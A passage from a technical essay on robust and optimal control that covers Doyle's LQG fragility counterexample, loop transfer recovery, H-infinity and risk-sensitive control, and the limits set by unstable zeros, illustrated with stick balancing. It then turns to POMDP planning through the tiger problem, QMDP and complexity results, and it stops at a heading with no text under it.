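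No positive q and σ can raise the upper limit above 1.0625, because f and d are always greater than 4 and c is therefore always greater than 16. Raising q makes the full-state regulator more tolerant of a weak motor but the LQG controller less tolerant of a strong one. Doyle noted that control engineers had often treated lowering the penalty on effort and raising the assumed disturbance as rough ways to make a design less sensitive, but in this example both reduce the margins.

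### Why the estimate makes the loop fragile

To see where the upper limit, 1 + 1/(df), comes from, suppose the motor is slightly too strong and the controller is holding a constant force u. The plant then has a resting point at x₁ = mu and x₂ = −mu, where the two variables sum to zero. Full-state feedback responds only to that sum, so it would apply no force there, and the constant force could not persist.

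The filter computes its prediction from the nominal motor. At the resting point it predicts a reading of u, but the sensor gives mu, leaving an unexplained difference of (m − 1)u. According to the noise model, anything unexpected comes from a disturbance that pushes both variables equally. The real cause is extra force from the motor, which pushes only the second. The filter has no way to represent this, so it corrects both estimates by the same amount. They come to rest at

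x̂₁ = u,  x̂₂ = −u − d(m − 1)u

and their sum is −d(m − 1)u instead of zero. The regulator multiplies this sum by −f and calls for a force of fd(m − 1)u. The force u has produced a command for more force in the same direction. If fd(m − 1) equals 1, the push sustains itself, and beyond that it grows. At q = σ = 1, an excess of 5.6 per cent is enough, because the filter and the regulator each multiply the error by 4.24.

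Raising σ shrinks the margin, even though it makes the filter rely more on the sensor, which might be expected to help when the model is poor. The filter still uses the model to calculate how each reading should change the two estimates, so a larger d makes the wrong correction bigger. With q fixed at 1, raising σ from 1 to 100 lowers the upper limit from 1.056 to 1.019, and raising it to 10,000 lowers it to 1.002. The result would be different if the assumed disturbance entered where the motor does. Doyle's closing suggestion of adding fictitious noise to the filter design was later developed into a method for recovering the margins.

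The regulator and the Kalman filter are each robust on their own. By duality, the filter has the same kind of guarantee as the regulator, and its estimation error still dies out if the correction gain is halved or increased without limit. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that when the two are combined, the regulator's full margins still hold at a point inside the LQG controller, but margins there don't protect against errors in the motor. The margins would also hold at the motor if someone updated the filter's model whenever the plant changed, which would require knowing the true plant. In Doyle's example, this update would remove the force from the estimation error again, and the loop would be stable for any m above 0.47, as with full measurement.

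### What the counterexample does and doesn't rule out

Doyle showed that no stability margin holds for every LQG controller. This doesn't imply that all or even most LQG controllers are fragile, and Doyle advised testing the margins of each design. Lehtomaki and colleagues say that some LQG controllers have better margins than the corresponding full-state regulators. They also reproduce a published single-input design with a phase margin below 10 degrees and warn that such controllers can look quite reasonable when judged by how the system responds over time.

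Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, is harsher, calling the LQR margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" because the policy becomes exceptionally fragile once it has to account for measurement uncertainty. That fairly describes Doyle's example but is too strong as a general rule. The wing-rock design, for instance, includes an observer that estimates disturbances. The observer contributes nothing to the loops at the aircraft's control inputs, which keep the LQR guarantee. It does limit the yaw-rate sensor's gain, but only to about 40 times the nominal value.

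Doyle's plant can still be controlled robustly with one sensor. A suitably tuned conventional controller, which combines the reading with its integral and a filtered derivative, keeps the loop stable for any m above one third and has a phase margin of 46 degrees, though it amplifies sensor noise. The fragility therefore comes largely from minimizing average cost under one exact description of the noise. Performance is poor even at this optimum, since at q = σ = 1 the cost rises from about 21 with the full state to about 401 with the estimate. A designer who compared the two costs would have some warning that the sensor was inadequate.

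The problem also affects plants that are stable without control. Doyle wrote that stable counterexamples were easy to construct but didn't give one. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) describes a stable discrete-time plant whose LQG controller becomes arbitrarily sensitive as the effort penalty and the sensor noise shrink together. In their examples, a better sensor makes the optimal controller more fragile, because the controller uses the sensor's accuracy to act more aggressively on the model. This fragility also makes such plants hard to learn from data.

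These examples are contrived, as Lee and colleagues say of their main one, but optimal controllers also come close to instability in practice. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, applied LQG to a mirror-alignment loop at LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. Each LIGO detector has more than 300 controllers, and their noise can mask faint signals. The interferometer has no natural penalty on actuator effort, its signals have transmission delays, and its noise varies by 8 to 12 orders of magnitude across frequencies. They explain that under these conditions the optimal solutions are so close to instability that a small change in the instrument, or even a numerical error, can make them unstable. They had to add an explicit robustness requirement to get acceptable gain and phase margins.

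### Regulators that measure everything and still have no margin

Full measurement doesn't secure the margins by itself. Kalman's inequality, as derived above, assumes that the cost has no term multiplying the state by the input. Take the plant x' = x + u again, but with the cost

(x + u)² + 0.01x²

The optimal policy is u = −1.1x. Any gain of 1 or less fails to stabilize the plant, so control is lost if the motor loses a tenth of its strength, even with a perfect sensor. The cost function is unusual in rewarding forces close to −x, which is the edge of stability.

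With several motors, the guarantee applies to each motor separately if the matrix R is diagonal, meaning that the cost penalizes each motor's effort by itself. If the cost also includes products of different motors' efforts, Kalman's inequality holds for certain mixtures of the commands instead of the commands themselves, and an error in one motor can be a large error in those mixtures. Lehtomaki and colleagues construct two-motor LQR examples in which an arbitrarily small error in the strength of one motor destabilizes the loop.

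The case most relevant to computer control is discrete time, in which the controller measures the state and updates its command in steps. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) notes that the guarantees are generally weaker there. For a single input, the algebra that gave Kalman's inequality now gives

|1 + ℓ|² ≥ R / (R + BᵀSB)

where BᵀSB is the future cost of the change that one unit of force makes to the next state. If effort is cheap, R is small and the lower bound is close to zero.

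Lee and colleagues give an example in which the margin vanishes. Their plant has A = [2 1; 0 2] and B = [0; 1], and each step costs (x₁ + x₂)² + σu², where σ is now the penalty on effort. The controller measures both variables exactly, so no estimator is involved. As σ shrinks, the optimal policy removes one part of any deviation almost at once, but another part barely decays because each step multiplies it by about 1 − √σ. An increase in the motor's gain of less than a fraction 2√σ then makes the loop unstable. At σ = 0.0001, a motor 2 per cent too strong is enough to destabilise it. For a physical plant with a fixed continuous-time cost, faster sampling moves the bound back towards 1, because the force applied in each step then changes the state less.

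## Designing for a model that may be wrong, 1979 to 2016

In Doyle's counterexample, a motor 6 per cent too strong could destabilize a system under optimal control. A year later, *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) gave a procedure for restoring the full-state margins. It keeps the LQG equations but deliberately misstates the noise in them. During the 1980s, other control theorists replaced average cost with worst-case cost as the design criterion. Neither method works on every plant, because some combinations of plant and sensor make every controller fragile.

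### Noise that isn't there

Let u be the force that the controller commands and a the force that the motor delivers. The filter knows only u. Subtracting its equation from the plant's, and leaving out the noise, gives the estimation error

e' = (A − LC)e + B(a − u)

The command −Kx̂ equals −Kx + Ke, so for a signal that varies as eˢᵗ,

u = −Kx + G(a − u),  G = K(sI − A + LC)⁻¹B

If G were zero, the command would be −Kx whatever the motor did, and the loop would have the LQR margins. Loop transfer recovery is a way of making G small. Take one motor and one sensor, and suppose that the filter gain is L = gB for some number g. Then

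G = K(sI − A)⁻¹B / (1 + g C(sI − A)⁻¹B)

and G shrinks towards zero at each frequency as g grows. With a gain in the direction of B, the filter corrects its estimate as if any surprising reading came from a surprising force. That is the right correction when the motor is at fault.

The designer gets such a gain by adding fictitious noise of strength σ at the plant input, which adds σBBᵀ to the matrix W in the filter's Riccati equation. If the sensor noise has strength 1, L/√σ approaches B as σ grows, which is the recovery condition.

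In Doyle's plant the disturbance pushed both state variables equally, and raising its strength made the margins worse. Now let it enter only where the motor does, and keep q = 1, so that both regulator gains are still f = 4.24. The upper limit on the motor's strength becomes

m < 1 + √(1 + σ) / (f l₁),  l₁ = 2 + √(2 + 2√(1 + σ))

where l₁ is the filter's first gain. The numerator grows like the square root of σ and l₁ only like its fourth root, so the limit rises without bound.

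| Assumed σ | Stable for m between | Phase margin | Mean squared error in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 and 1.08 | 9° | 10 |
| 10⁶ | 0.52 and 6.05 | 51° | 12,000 |
| 10¹² | 0.47 and over 167 | 61° | 350 million |

The full-state regulator tolerates any m above 0.47 and has a phase margin of 62 degrees, so the last row recovers nearly all of that robustness. Under Doyle's original noise, a σ of 10¹² would leave the upper limit on m less than a millionth above 1. Moving the noise to the motor does little by itself, as the first row shows, so the designer also has to exaggerate the noise enormously.

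### What recovery costs

The last column of the table assumes that the real disturbance enters at the motor with strength 1. A filter designed for a disturbance a million times as strong follows the sensor so closely that most of the sensor's noise passes into the estimate and then into the motor command. Oranc and Phillips (1987), in *Improving Stability Margins in Discrete-Time LQG Controllers*, list this loss of optimality as the method's main problem. They add that recovery extends the loop's high gain to higher frequencies, where vibrations missing from the model might make the loop unstable. A designer would therefore stop well short of 10¹². Some researchers added the fictitious noise only at the frequencies where the margins were poor.

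Oranc and Phillips tried to do without the false noise. They kept the optimal filter but replaced the fixed gain K with a small dynamic system, calculated to reproduce the full-state loop at the motor. On one two-variable plant, this system reproduced the loop, but it needed gains above 100,000 and was itself highly unstable, so they judged it unacceptable in practice. On plants where the calculation gave reasonable gains, the margins were already adequate and hardly changed.

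A mirror-image version protects against errors on the sensor side. In their lecture notes *LQG/Loop Transfer Recovery (LTR)*, Chen and Tomizuka first choose the filter gain so that the filter's feedback loop has good margins, then lower the penalty on control effort until the whole loop approaches the filter's loop. They remark that this is "not even a stochastic control design method". The designer uses the noise strengths as tuning parameters, and they no longer describe any noise.

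The original procedure requires a square plant, which has as many sensors as motors, though later work extended it to some plants where the numbers differ. The procedure also requires that the plant have no unstable zeros, which is much harder to relax. A zero is a value of s at which C(sI − A)⁻¹B vanishes, so that a suitable force growing as eˢᵗ produces no reading. The zero is unstable if s has a positive real part. As g grows in the formula for G, some of the filter's growth rates approach the plant's zeros, so with an unstable zero the gain L = gB would make the filter unstable. The Kalman filter remains stable because it has a different gain, but G then stays away from zero however large σ becomes.

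### Replacing the average with the worst case

Loop transfer recovery distorts the noise model to get a result that the LQG criterion doesn't require. George Zames proposed a different criterion in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981). LQG design assumes that the designer knows the disturbance's power at each frequency, but Zames pointed out that designers often know only a set to which the disturbance belongs. In audio equipment, for example, the disturbance may be any of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz, rather than a single signal spread over the whole band. A controller that does well on average over the band can do badly at the one frequency where the disturbance occurs.

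Zames therefore measured a system by its largest amplification of any input. For a stable linear system, this is the peak of its frequency response, called the H∞ norm after a space of functions that the mathematician G. H. Hardy studied. The amplification of two systems in series is at most the product of their separate amplifications. This makes the norm more practical for studying model error than the quadratic measure used in LQG, which has no rule that simple.

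The resulting design problem took several years to solve. A general method existed by 1984, but it required solving a series of Riccati equations of increasing size and produced very complicated controllers. In *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, Doyle, Glover and colleagues (1989) reduced the work to solving two Riccati equations the size of the plant, which yield a controller with as many state variables as the plant.

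Their problem can be read as a game. The controller picks the force u, and an opponent picks both the disturbance w and the sensor error v, knowing the controller's policy. (Reinforcement-learning researchers later studied opponents who tamper only with the observations.) The controller tries to keep

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt − γ² ∫ (wᵀW⁻¹w + vᵀV⁻¹v) dt

below zero for every choice the opponent could make. The second integral is the energy that the opponent spends, scaled by the strengths W and V. If the controller succeeds, the cost is always less than γ² times that energy, so γ bounds the amplification. The designer then looks for the smallest γ at which success is possible.

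Suppose first that the controller measures the full state. The argument that split the LQG cost also works here, with one more square to complete. Starting and ending at rest, and ignoring v,

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²wᵀW⁻¹w) dt = ∫ (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx) dt − γ² ∫ (w − w*)ᵀW⁻¹(w − w*) dt

where K = R⁻¹BᵀX, w* = WXx/γ², and X solves the first of these equations:

AᵀX + XA − X(BR⁻¹Bᵀ − W/γ²)X + Q = 0

AY + YAᵀ − Y(CᵀV⁻¹C − Q/γ²)Y + W = 0

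Setting u = −Kx makes the first squared term zero, and the rest can't be positive. The opponent's best reply is w*, a disturbance that depends on the state.

With only observations, the controller can't compute Kx and has to estimate it, while the opponent can be expected to push with something like w*. The second equation comes from this estimation problem. A controller that achieves γ exists if and only if both equations have suitable solutions (positive semidefinite ones that give stable dynamics) and the largest eigenvalue of XY is less than γ². One such controller is u = −Kx̂, with

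x̂' = Ax̂ + Bu + WXx̂/γ² + ZL(y − Cx̂)

L = YCᵀV⁻¹,  Z = (I − YX/γ²)⁻¹

As γ grows, every term containing 1/γ² disappears and the LQG controller returns.

In LQG, the regulator's equation contained no noise strengths and the filter's contained no cost weights. Here W appears in the equation for X and Q in the equation for Y, and the filter's gain ZL depends on both solutions. Doyle and colleagues trace this to a difference in what the best estimate is. For average squared error, the best estimate of any combination of state variables is that combination of the best state estimates, so the filter can be designed without knowing how the controller will use them. This is no longer true against an opponent. The error that matters for control is the error in Kx, so the filter has to be designed to estimate Kx in particular.

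### What caution costs on the one-variable plant

The unstable plant used earlier, x' = x + u + w with y = x + v, Q = 3, R = 1, W = 8 and V = 1, shows the size of these effects. The two equations become

2X − (1 − 8/γ²)X² + 3 = 0

2Y − (1 − 3/γ²)Y² + 8 = 0

With the full state measured, only the first equation matters, and it has a positive solution for any γ above √8, about 2.83. With the noisy sensor, the condition XY < γ² fails at a much higher γ, 1 + √12, or about 4.46, where each equation still has a positive solution. Doyle and colleagues expect this coupling condition to be the first to fail in most problems.

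| Controller | Worst amplification | Average cost | Weakest motor that keeps the loop stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG | 8.4 | 60 | 50 per cent |
| H∞ with γ = 6 | 5.7 | 82 | 34 per cent |
| H∞ with γ = 5 | 5.0 | 151 | 28 per cent |

The first step down seems a reasonable trade-off, the second much less so. Near the limit, Z, and with it the filter gain, grows without bound, and the average cost rises steeply. An engineer who trusts the noise model has no reason to accept this higher cost, and the argument for accepting it depends on the last column.

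### From a norm bound to a guarantee

The small-gain theorem connects the worst-case amplification to model error. It treats the model error as a separate system Δ that takes a signal from the nominal loop, changes it and feeds the result back in as a disturbance. If Δ amplifies by at most 1/γ and the loop by less than γ, each trip around multiplies the signal by less than 1, so no signal can sustain itself and the combined system is stable.

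For the one-variable plant, let the motor's response be 1 + δ times its nominal response. The error adds a force δu, which enters at the same point as w. With the γ = 5 controller, a disturbance at the motor is amplified by at most 1.38 by the time it reaches the command, so the loop stays stable as long as |δ| is below 1/1.38, or 0.72, at every frequency. This covers a motor at just over 28 per cent of its nominal strength, as well as any other error within that bound, whatever its timing. The theorem does not cover a motor at three times its nominal strength, although this loop tolerates one. The theorem uses only the size of the error, so its bound can be very conservative when the designer knows the error's form.

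The guarantee covers only errors that enter and leave the loop where the designer assumed they would. Keeping the amplification from wind to position small does little to ensure that the controller tolerates a weak motor. To cover that error, the designer has to include a disturbance at the motor and a penalty on the command, so that the bound applies to the loop that a motor error would close.

Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, apply this argument to the gap between a simulator and the real machine. If the gap has an amplification of at most 1/γ, any fixed gain that keeps the nominal loop's amplification below γ will stabilize the machine. Their guarantee assumes that the controller measures the full state.

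### Penalizing variable costs

The criterion in Cui and colleagues' title offers another way to the same controllers, one that keeps the noise random. Let C stand for the total cost of a run. Risk-sensitive LQG minimizes

2γ² log E[exp(C / 2γ²)]

in place of E[C], averaged over time when the run is long. For large γ this is approximately the mean of C plus its variance divided by 4γ², so it penalizes policies whose cost varies. Suppose that 2γ² = 50 and a policy costs 0 or 100 with equal probability. Its mean cost is 50, but the criterion gives it 71.7, so a policy that always costs 60 is preferable.

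David Jacobson introduced the exponential cost for a fully measured state and found that it leads to the same equations as a game against an opponent. γ plays the same role in both problems. As γ goes to infinity, the controller becomes the ordinary LQG controller. When γ is below some threshold, the expected exponential cost is infinite under every policy, just as no controller can win the game. The risk-sensitive optimum therefore has the small-gain guarantee, even though it is defined without reference to model error.

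*Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (Whittle, 1981) solved the problem with noisy observations and showed that modified forms of certainty equivalence and separation still hold. Doyle and colleagues explain the modification in terms of past and future "stress". Past stress measures how much disturbance would have been needed to bring the plant to a state x, given the readings, and future stress measures how much loss could follow from x. The controller acts as if it had observed the x for which the sum of the two is largest.

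In one dimension the future stress is Xx², and the past stress falls off as −γ²(x − x̄)²/Y around a filtered estimate x̄. Their sum is largest at

x̂ = x̄ / (1 − XY/γ²)

With γ = 5 in the example above, a filtered estimate of 1 makes the controller act as if the state were 3.4. The formula also explains the coupling condition. If XY exceeds γ², the forward cost rises faster than the evidence against extreme states, so the sum has no maximum and there is no worst case.

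### Limits that hold for every controller

All these methods choose among controllers, but some plants have no good controller. Zames had already shown in 1981 that a plant's unstable zeros determine how far feedback can suppress disturbances, and that feedback can suppress disturbances as strongly as desired if the plant has no such zeros and the model is exact.

An unstable plant that also has an unstable zero is harder to control. Let ℓ(s) be the loop gain as before. The sensitivity S(s) = 1/(1 + ℓ(s)) is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance (S no longer stands for the regulator's matrix). Two values of S don't depend on the controller. At an unstable zero z, the loop gain is zero because the force produces no reading there, so S(z) = 1. At an unstable pole p, which is a growth rate of the uncontrolled plant, the loop gain is infinite, so S(p) = 0.

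Now write

S(s) = [(s − p)/(s + p)] S₀(s)

The fraction has size 1 for every sine wave, so S₀ and S have the same peak. At z the fraction equals (z − p)/(z + p), which means that S₀(z) = (z + p)/(z − p). By the maximum modulus theorem, a function that is analytic and bounded in the right half of the complex plane is nowhere larger there than its peak on the imaginary axis, which is where the sine waves lie. Hence

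peak of |S| ≥ |(z + p)/(z − p)|

For p = 1 and z = 1.5, the bound is 2.5/0.5 = 5. With any controller, feedback amplifies disturbances at some frequency at least fivefold, and 1 + ℓ comes within 0.2 of zero. When the controller measures the full state, 1 + ℓ stays at least 1 away from zero by Kalman's inequality. No filter could therefore recover the full-state loop on this plant, which also shows why loop transfer recovery excludes unstable zeros.

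The same bound applies to T = 1 − S, which describes the loop's response to sensor noise and multiplies the relative model error in the small-gain argument. A peak of 5 means that some error of 20 per cent or less in the plant's response, with the worst timing, destabilizes the loop. A better controller can fix the problem with Doyle's plant, which has no unstable zero, but only a different plant or sensor would help here.

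### Where to look when balancing a stick

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, found a case that anyone can try at home. They modeled a person balancing a stick on one hand as a cart with a pole, where the only measurement is the horizontal position of the point on the stick that the person is looking at. The stick has an effective length l, two thirds of its real length, and the person looks at height l₀. Let M be the effective mass of the person's arm (or of the whole body, if the person moves it too), m the effective mass of the stick and g gravity. Near upright, the unstable pole is

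p = √((M + m)g / (Ml))

If the person looks below l, there is also an unstable zero at

z = √(g / (l − l₀))

The zero corresponds to a motion in which the stick tips over while the hand moves the other way at just the rate that keeps the watched point still, so the eye detects no movement. Looking higher on the stick makes this motion faster and moves the zero away from the pole. The zero disappears when l₀ = l.

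Human reactions add a delay τ, which multiplies the lower bound on the peak of T by e^(pτ). For an arm of 3.25 kilograms, a stick of 0.1 kilograms and an effective length of one metre, p is about 3.2 per second, and Leong and Doyle's formula gives the following minimum amplification of visual noise:

| Height of the point watched | Without delay | With a delay of 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 | 2.6 |
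| 0.8 m | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 m | 6.1 | 16 |
| 0 m (the hand) | 132 | 343 |

Shortening the stick also makes the task harder, because p rises, but the effect is much smaller than that of looking lower on the stick. With the same delay, a stick of half the effective length, watched at its own effective length, has a minimum of 3.9. Watching the long stick halfway up gives a minimum about four times as high. Leong and Doyle suggest testing this with an extendable pointer while wearing a cap to block peripheral vision, which would otherwise supply the missing information. By their formula the stick's weight hardly matters, so a 20-kilogram gym bar is about as easy to balance as a light stick.

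They acknowledge that the model is crude, because real sticks fall in two directions and people aren't linear controllers. They compare its predictions only qualitatively with everyday experience and earlier experiments. The bound is exact for the linear model and holds for any linear feedback rule with fixed gains, including one that a learning algorithm finds by trial and error.

Leong and Doyle also show that reducing the amplification at one frequency must raise it elsewhere. For the stick,

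(1/π) ∫ ln|T(jω)| · p/(p² + ω²) dω ≥ pτ + ln|(p + z)/(p − z)|

where the integral runs over all frequencies and the last term drops out if there is no unstable zero. The left side is a weighted average of the logarithm of the amplification. A controller that pushes it down in one range pays for it in another, which engineers call the waterbed effect. Leong and Doyle argue that this is why a stick sways more as the task gets harder: once the right side is large, the controller can only choose the frequencies at which the amplification is high.

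A second measurement can remove the problem. The camera beside the cart measures both the cart's position and the pole's angle, and a falling pole always changes at least one of them. If the camera measured only the cart's position, even the best linear feedback for a cart and pole of these dimensions would amplify the camera's noise at some frequency by a factor of at least 132.

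## Planning over beliefs about the state, 1965 to 2026

A Kalman filter's mean and covariance are enough when the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian, but they can be misleading for other beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that is almost certainly in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. The mean of that belief lies between the two, where the robot almost certainly isn't. A planner for such problems has to work with the whole distribution over states, and in general no formula as simple as u = −Kx̂ gives the best action.

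In 1965, Karl Åström worked out the theory of planning over beliefs about the state for systems with finitely many states. Edward Sondik turned the theory into an algorithm in his 1971 thesis and a 1973 paper with Richard Smallwood. The algorithm finds exact optimal policies for small problems, and many later solvers are modified versions of it.

### The value of a belief

Because the belief b is a sufficient statistic for the history, the planner can treat it as the state of a fully observed decision process. Let V(b) be the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can earn starting from b. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

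V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b') ]

where b' is the updated belief after action a and observation o. The first sum is the expected immediate reward. The second averages the future value over the observations that might arrive, so an action that earns nothing can still be the best one if its observations lead to more valuable beliefs. The probing that dual control calls for comes out of this calculation without a separate term for it.

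When the model is correct, b(s) is the true probability of s, so the first sum is the agent's true expected reward. Kaelbling and colleagues give this explanation because the agent may seem to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state.

There are infinitely many beliefs, so a computer can't store V(b) as a table. Sondik's solution was to store plans instead. A plan for t steps specifies a first action and then, for each observation that might follow, a plan for the remaining t − 1 steps. If the first action is a, and αₒ lists the values of the plan that follows observation o, the whole plan earns on average

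α(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Σₒ T(s, a, s') O(s', a, o) αₒ(s')

when it starts in state s. This list of numbers, one for each state, is the plan's α-vector. An agent with belief b expects the plan to earn Σₛ b(s) α(s), and the best it can do in t steps is

Vₜ(b) = max over α of Σₛ b(s) α(s)

Each plan's value is a linear function of the belief, so Vₜ is the maximum of a finite set of linear functions. Bellman's equation preserves this form even though both Pr(o | b, a) and b' depend on b, because Bayes' rule divides by Pr(o | b, a) to get b' and Bellman's equation multiplies by the same factor, which cancels.

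The surface is also convex, so free information never lowers the value, again provided that the model is right. An observation replaces the current belief with one of several new ones, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is the belief the agent would have had without it. On a convex surface, the average height at the new beliefs is at least the height at their average.

### The tiger problem

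The standard small example comes from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the reward's door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

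Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is then worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

At the start p is 0.5, and opening either door is worth −45. If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left, p rises to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door is still worth −6.5. Hearing the tiger on the left a second time raises p to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, and opening that door is then worth about +6.7. If the agent hears the tiger on the right the second time, p goes back to 0.5.

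A controller that acts as if the most likely state were certain does badly here. It has no reason to listen, because listening would be useless if it knew where the tiger was. Even if it listens once to break the tie at 0.5, it opens a door after the first report and meets the tiger 15 per cent of the time. Certainty equivalence is optimal in LQG, but here it yields a negative expected reward where a better policy would yield a positive one.

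The optimal policy in the discounted problem is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. The effect of requiring a different lead is easy to calculate if one ignores discounting and averages the reward over a long run:

| Lead required | Chance of avoiding the tiger | Listens per door opened | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −3.75 |
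| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 0.63 |

The agent earns more per door if it waits for a lead of three instead of two, but the extra listening takes time it could have spent opening other doors.

The agent can run this policy by counting, without computing beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues extracted the counter automatically from the solution, as a small graph whose nodes are actions and whose arrows are observations. The graph can get much larger with a poorer sensor. For example, if listening is only 65 per cent accurate, the agent has to wait for a lead of five. Nobody knows of a general limit on the size of the graph in terms of the size of the problem.

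### Why the plans multiply

With one step left, the tiger problem has three plans. Each plan's α-vector gives its value if the tiger is on the left, then its value if the tiger is on the right. The vectors are (10, −100) for opening the right-hand door, (−100, 10) for opening the left-hand door and (−1, −1) for listening. Opening a door is best only if p, the probability that the tiger is on the left, is above 0.9 or below 0.1.

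With two steps left and no discounting, one plan is to listen, then open the right-hand door if the sound came from the left and otherwise listen again. If the tiger is on the left, this plan earns −1 + 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 1 = 7.35. If the tiger is on the right, it earns −1 − 0.15 × 100 − 0.85 × 1 = −16.85. At p = 0.85 its value is about 3.7, whereas opening the door immediately and listening afterwards is worth −7.5. Whatever its belief, the agent does at least as well by listening first when two steps remain, because opening a door first would leave it with one step and no information about the tiger's new position.

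There are 27 two-step plans, since each combines one of three actions with one of three follow-up plans for each of two sounds. Only five of them are best anywhere. Without pruning, the number of plans would grow to 2,187 with three steps and to more than 14 million with four. In general, if the previous step left N vectors, the next step creates up to

|A| × N^|Z|

where |A| is the number of actions and |Z| the number of possible observations. The solver can discard any vector that lies below the surface formed by the others, but it may have to solve a linear program for each vector to find out. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, call this growth with the number of steps the curse of history. The more familiar curse of dimensionality is that the belief has as many entries as there are states. A robot on a 10 by 10 grid already has a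 belief with a hundred entries.

Tracking the belief is much easier than planning with it. Pineau and colleagues report that robots can update beliefs over a million states in real time, while exact planning seemed infeasible beyond a few dozen states. Better algorithms raised that limit only slightly. Kaelbling and colleagues' "witness" algorithm avoids generating most of the useless plans by searching for beliefs at which the current set of plans is not yet good enough. They also describe a method from Sondik's thesis that apparently nobody implemented for more than 25 years, and that then proved faster than every other algorithm that predates theirs.

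With an infinite horizon, the surface stays convex but may have infinitely many facets. If rewards are discounted, those in the distant future hardly count, so a long enough finite plan comes as close to the optimum as desired. In the tiger problem, the structure of the optimal policy stops changing after 56 steps of the calculation.

### QMDP and the agent that waits forever

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, studied a much cheaper approach, known as QMDP. It first solves the problem as though the agent could see the state. This gives Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on with the state visible. The agent then chooses the action with the largest average,

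Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

Unlike the most-likely-state controller, QMDP accounts for present uncertainty, but it wrongly assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action.

In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 on every step, for a discounted total of 10/0.05 = 200. Its rewards from the next step onward are worth 0.95 × 200 = 190, whatever the agent does now. At p = 0.5, QMDP therefore values opening a door at −45 + 190 = 145 and listening at −1 + 190 = 189. It keeps listening until p rises above 0.9 or falls below 0.1, which is the optimal policy.

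This success is an accident. Suppose the agent can also wait, which has zero reward, reveals nothing and leaves the tiger where it is. QMDP values waiting at 190, one more than listening, so at p = 0.5 it waits. Its belief stays at 0.5, so it waits forever and collects no reward. The optimal policy never waits and collects about 19.4 in discounted reward. QMDP selected listening in the original problem only because it was the least penalized way to avoid opening a door. It gives information no value, since it assumes that the state will be fully known one step later, whatever the agent does.

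The feedback problem with the motor that might be wired backwards had the same outcome, an idle controller that never learns. QMDP can still be a sensible choice when the agent learns what it needs in the course of doing its job. It also gives an upper bound on the true value, because no real sensor is better than seeing the state. The bound can be loose. In the original tiger problem, it is 189 for a starting belief whose true value is 19.4.

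### How hard the problem is in the worst case

A better exact algorithm probably can't remove the difficulty. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compared three versions of the planning problem. If the agent sees the state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is NP-complete if the agent sees nothing, and PSPACE-complete if it sees partial observations over a finite horizon.

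PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists expect them to be harder than NP-complete problems. The blind agent's problem is easier than the partially sighted agent's because a blind agent needs only a single list of actions, whose value is quick to check. A partially sighted agent's plan branches with each observation and may be too large to write down.

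Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that even unlimited precomputation most likely cannot guarantee an optimal policy that the agent could then run with polynomial time and memory. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that searching only for the best policy with a short description lowers the complexity to a class called NP^PP, which is still at least as hard as NP. Even calculating the expected reward of one given small policy is hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, polynomial-time algorithms are also unlikely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best.

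Planning is harder still with an infinite horizon. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy achieves more than a given value. The proof builds on an older result about machines that read a string of letters and change state at random. No algorithm can decide in general whether some string makes such a machine accept with a probability above a given threshold. Choosing the letters is the same task as choosing actions without observations.

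This result covers the exact question of whether the value exceeds the threshold, for both discounted and undiscounted rewards. Madani and colleagues extend it to approximation only for undiscounted objectives. With discounting, a planner can ignore rewards beyond a long enough horizon. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95, all rewards after step 200 together change the total by at most 0.07. An algorithm can therefore approximate the optimal value as closely as desired, although this may take impossibly long. It may still never determine whether a value that appears to equal the threshold is slightly above it.

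All of these are also worst-case results. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every problem, but a given robot may never face the hard problems. Later work identified classes of problems that are provably easier.

### Planning at selected beliefs

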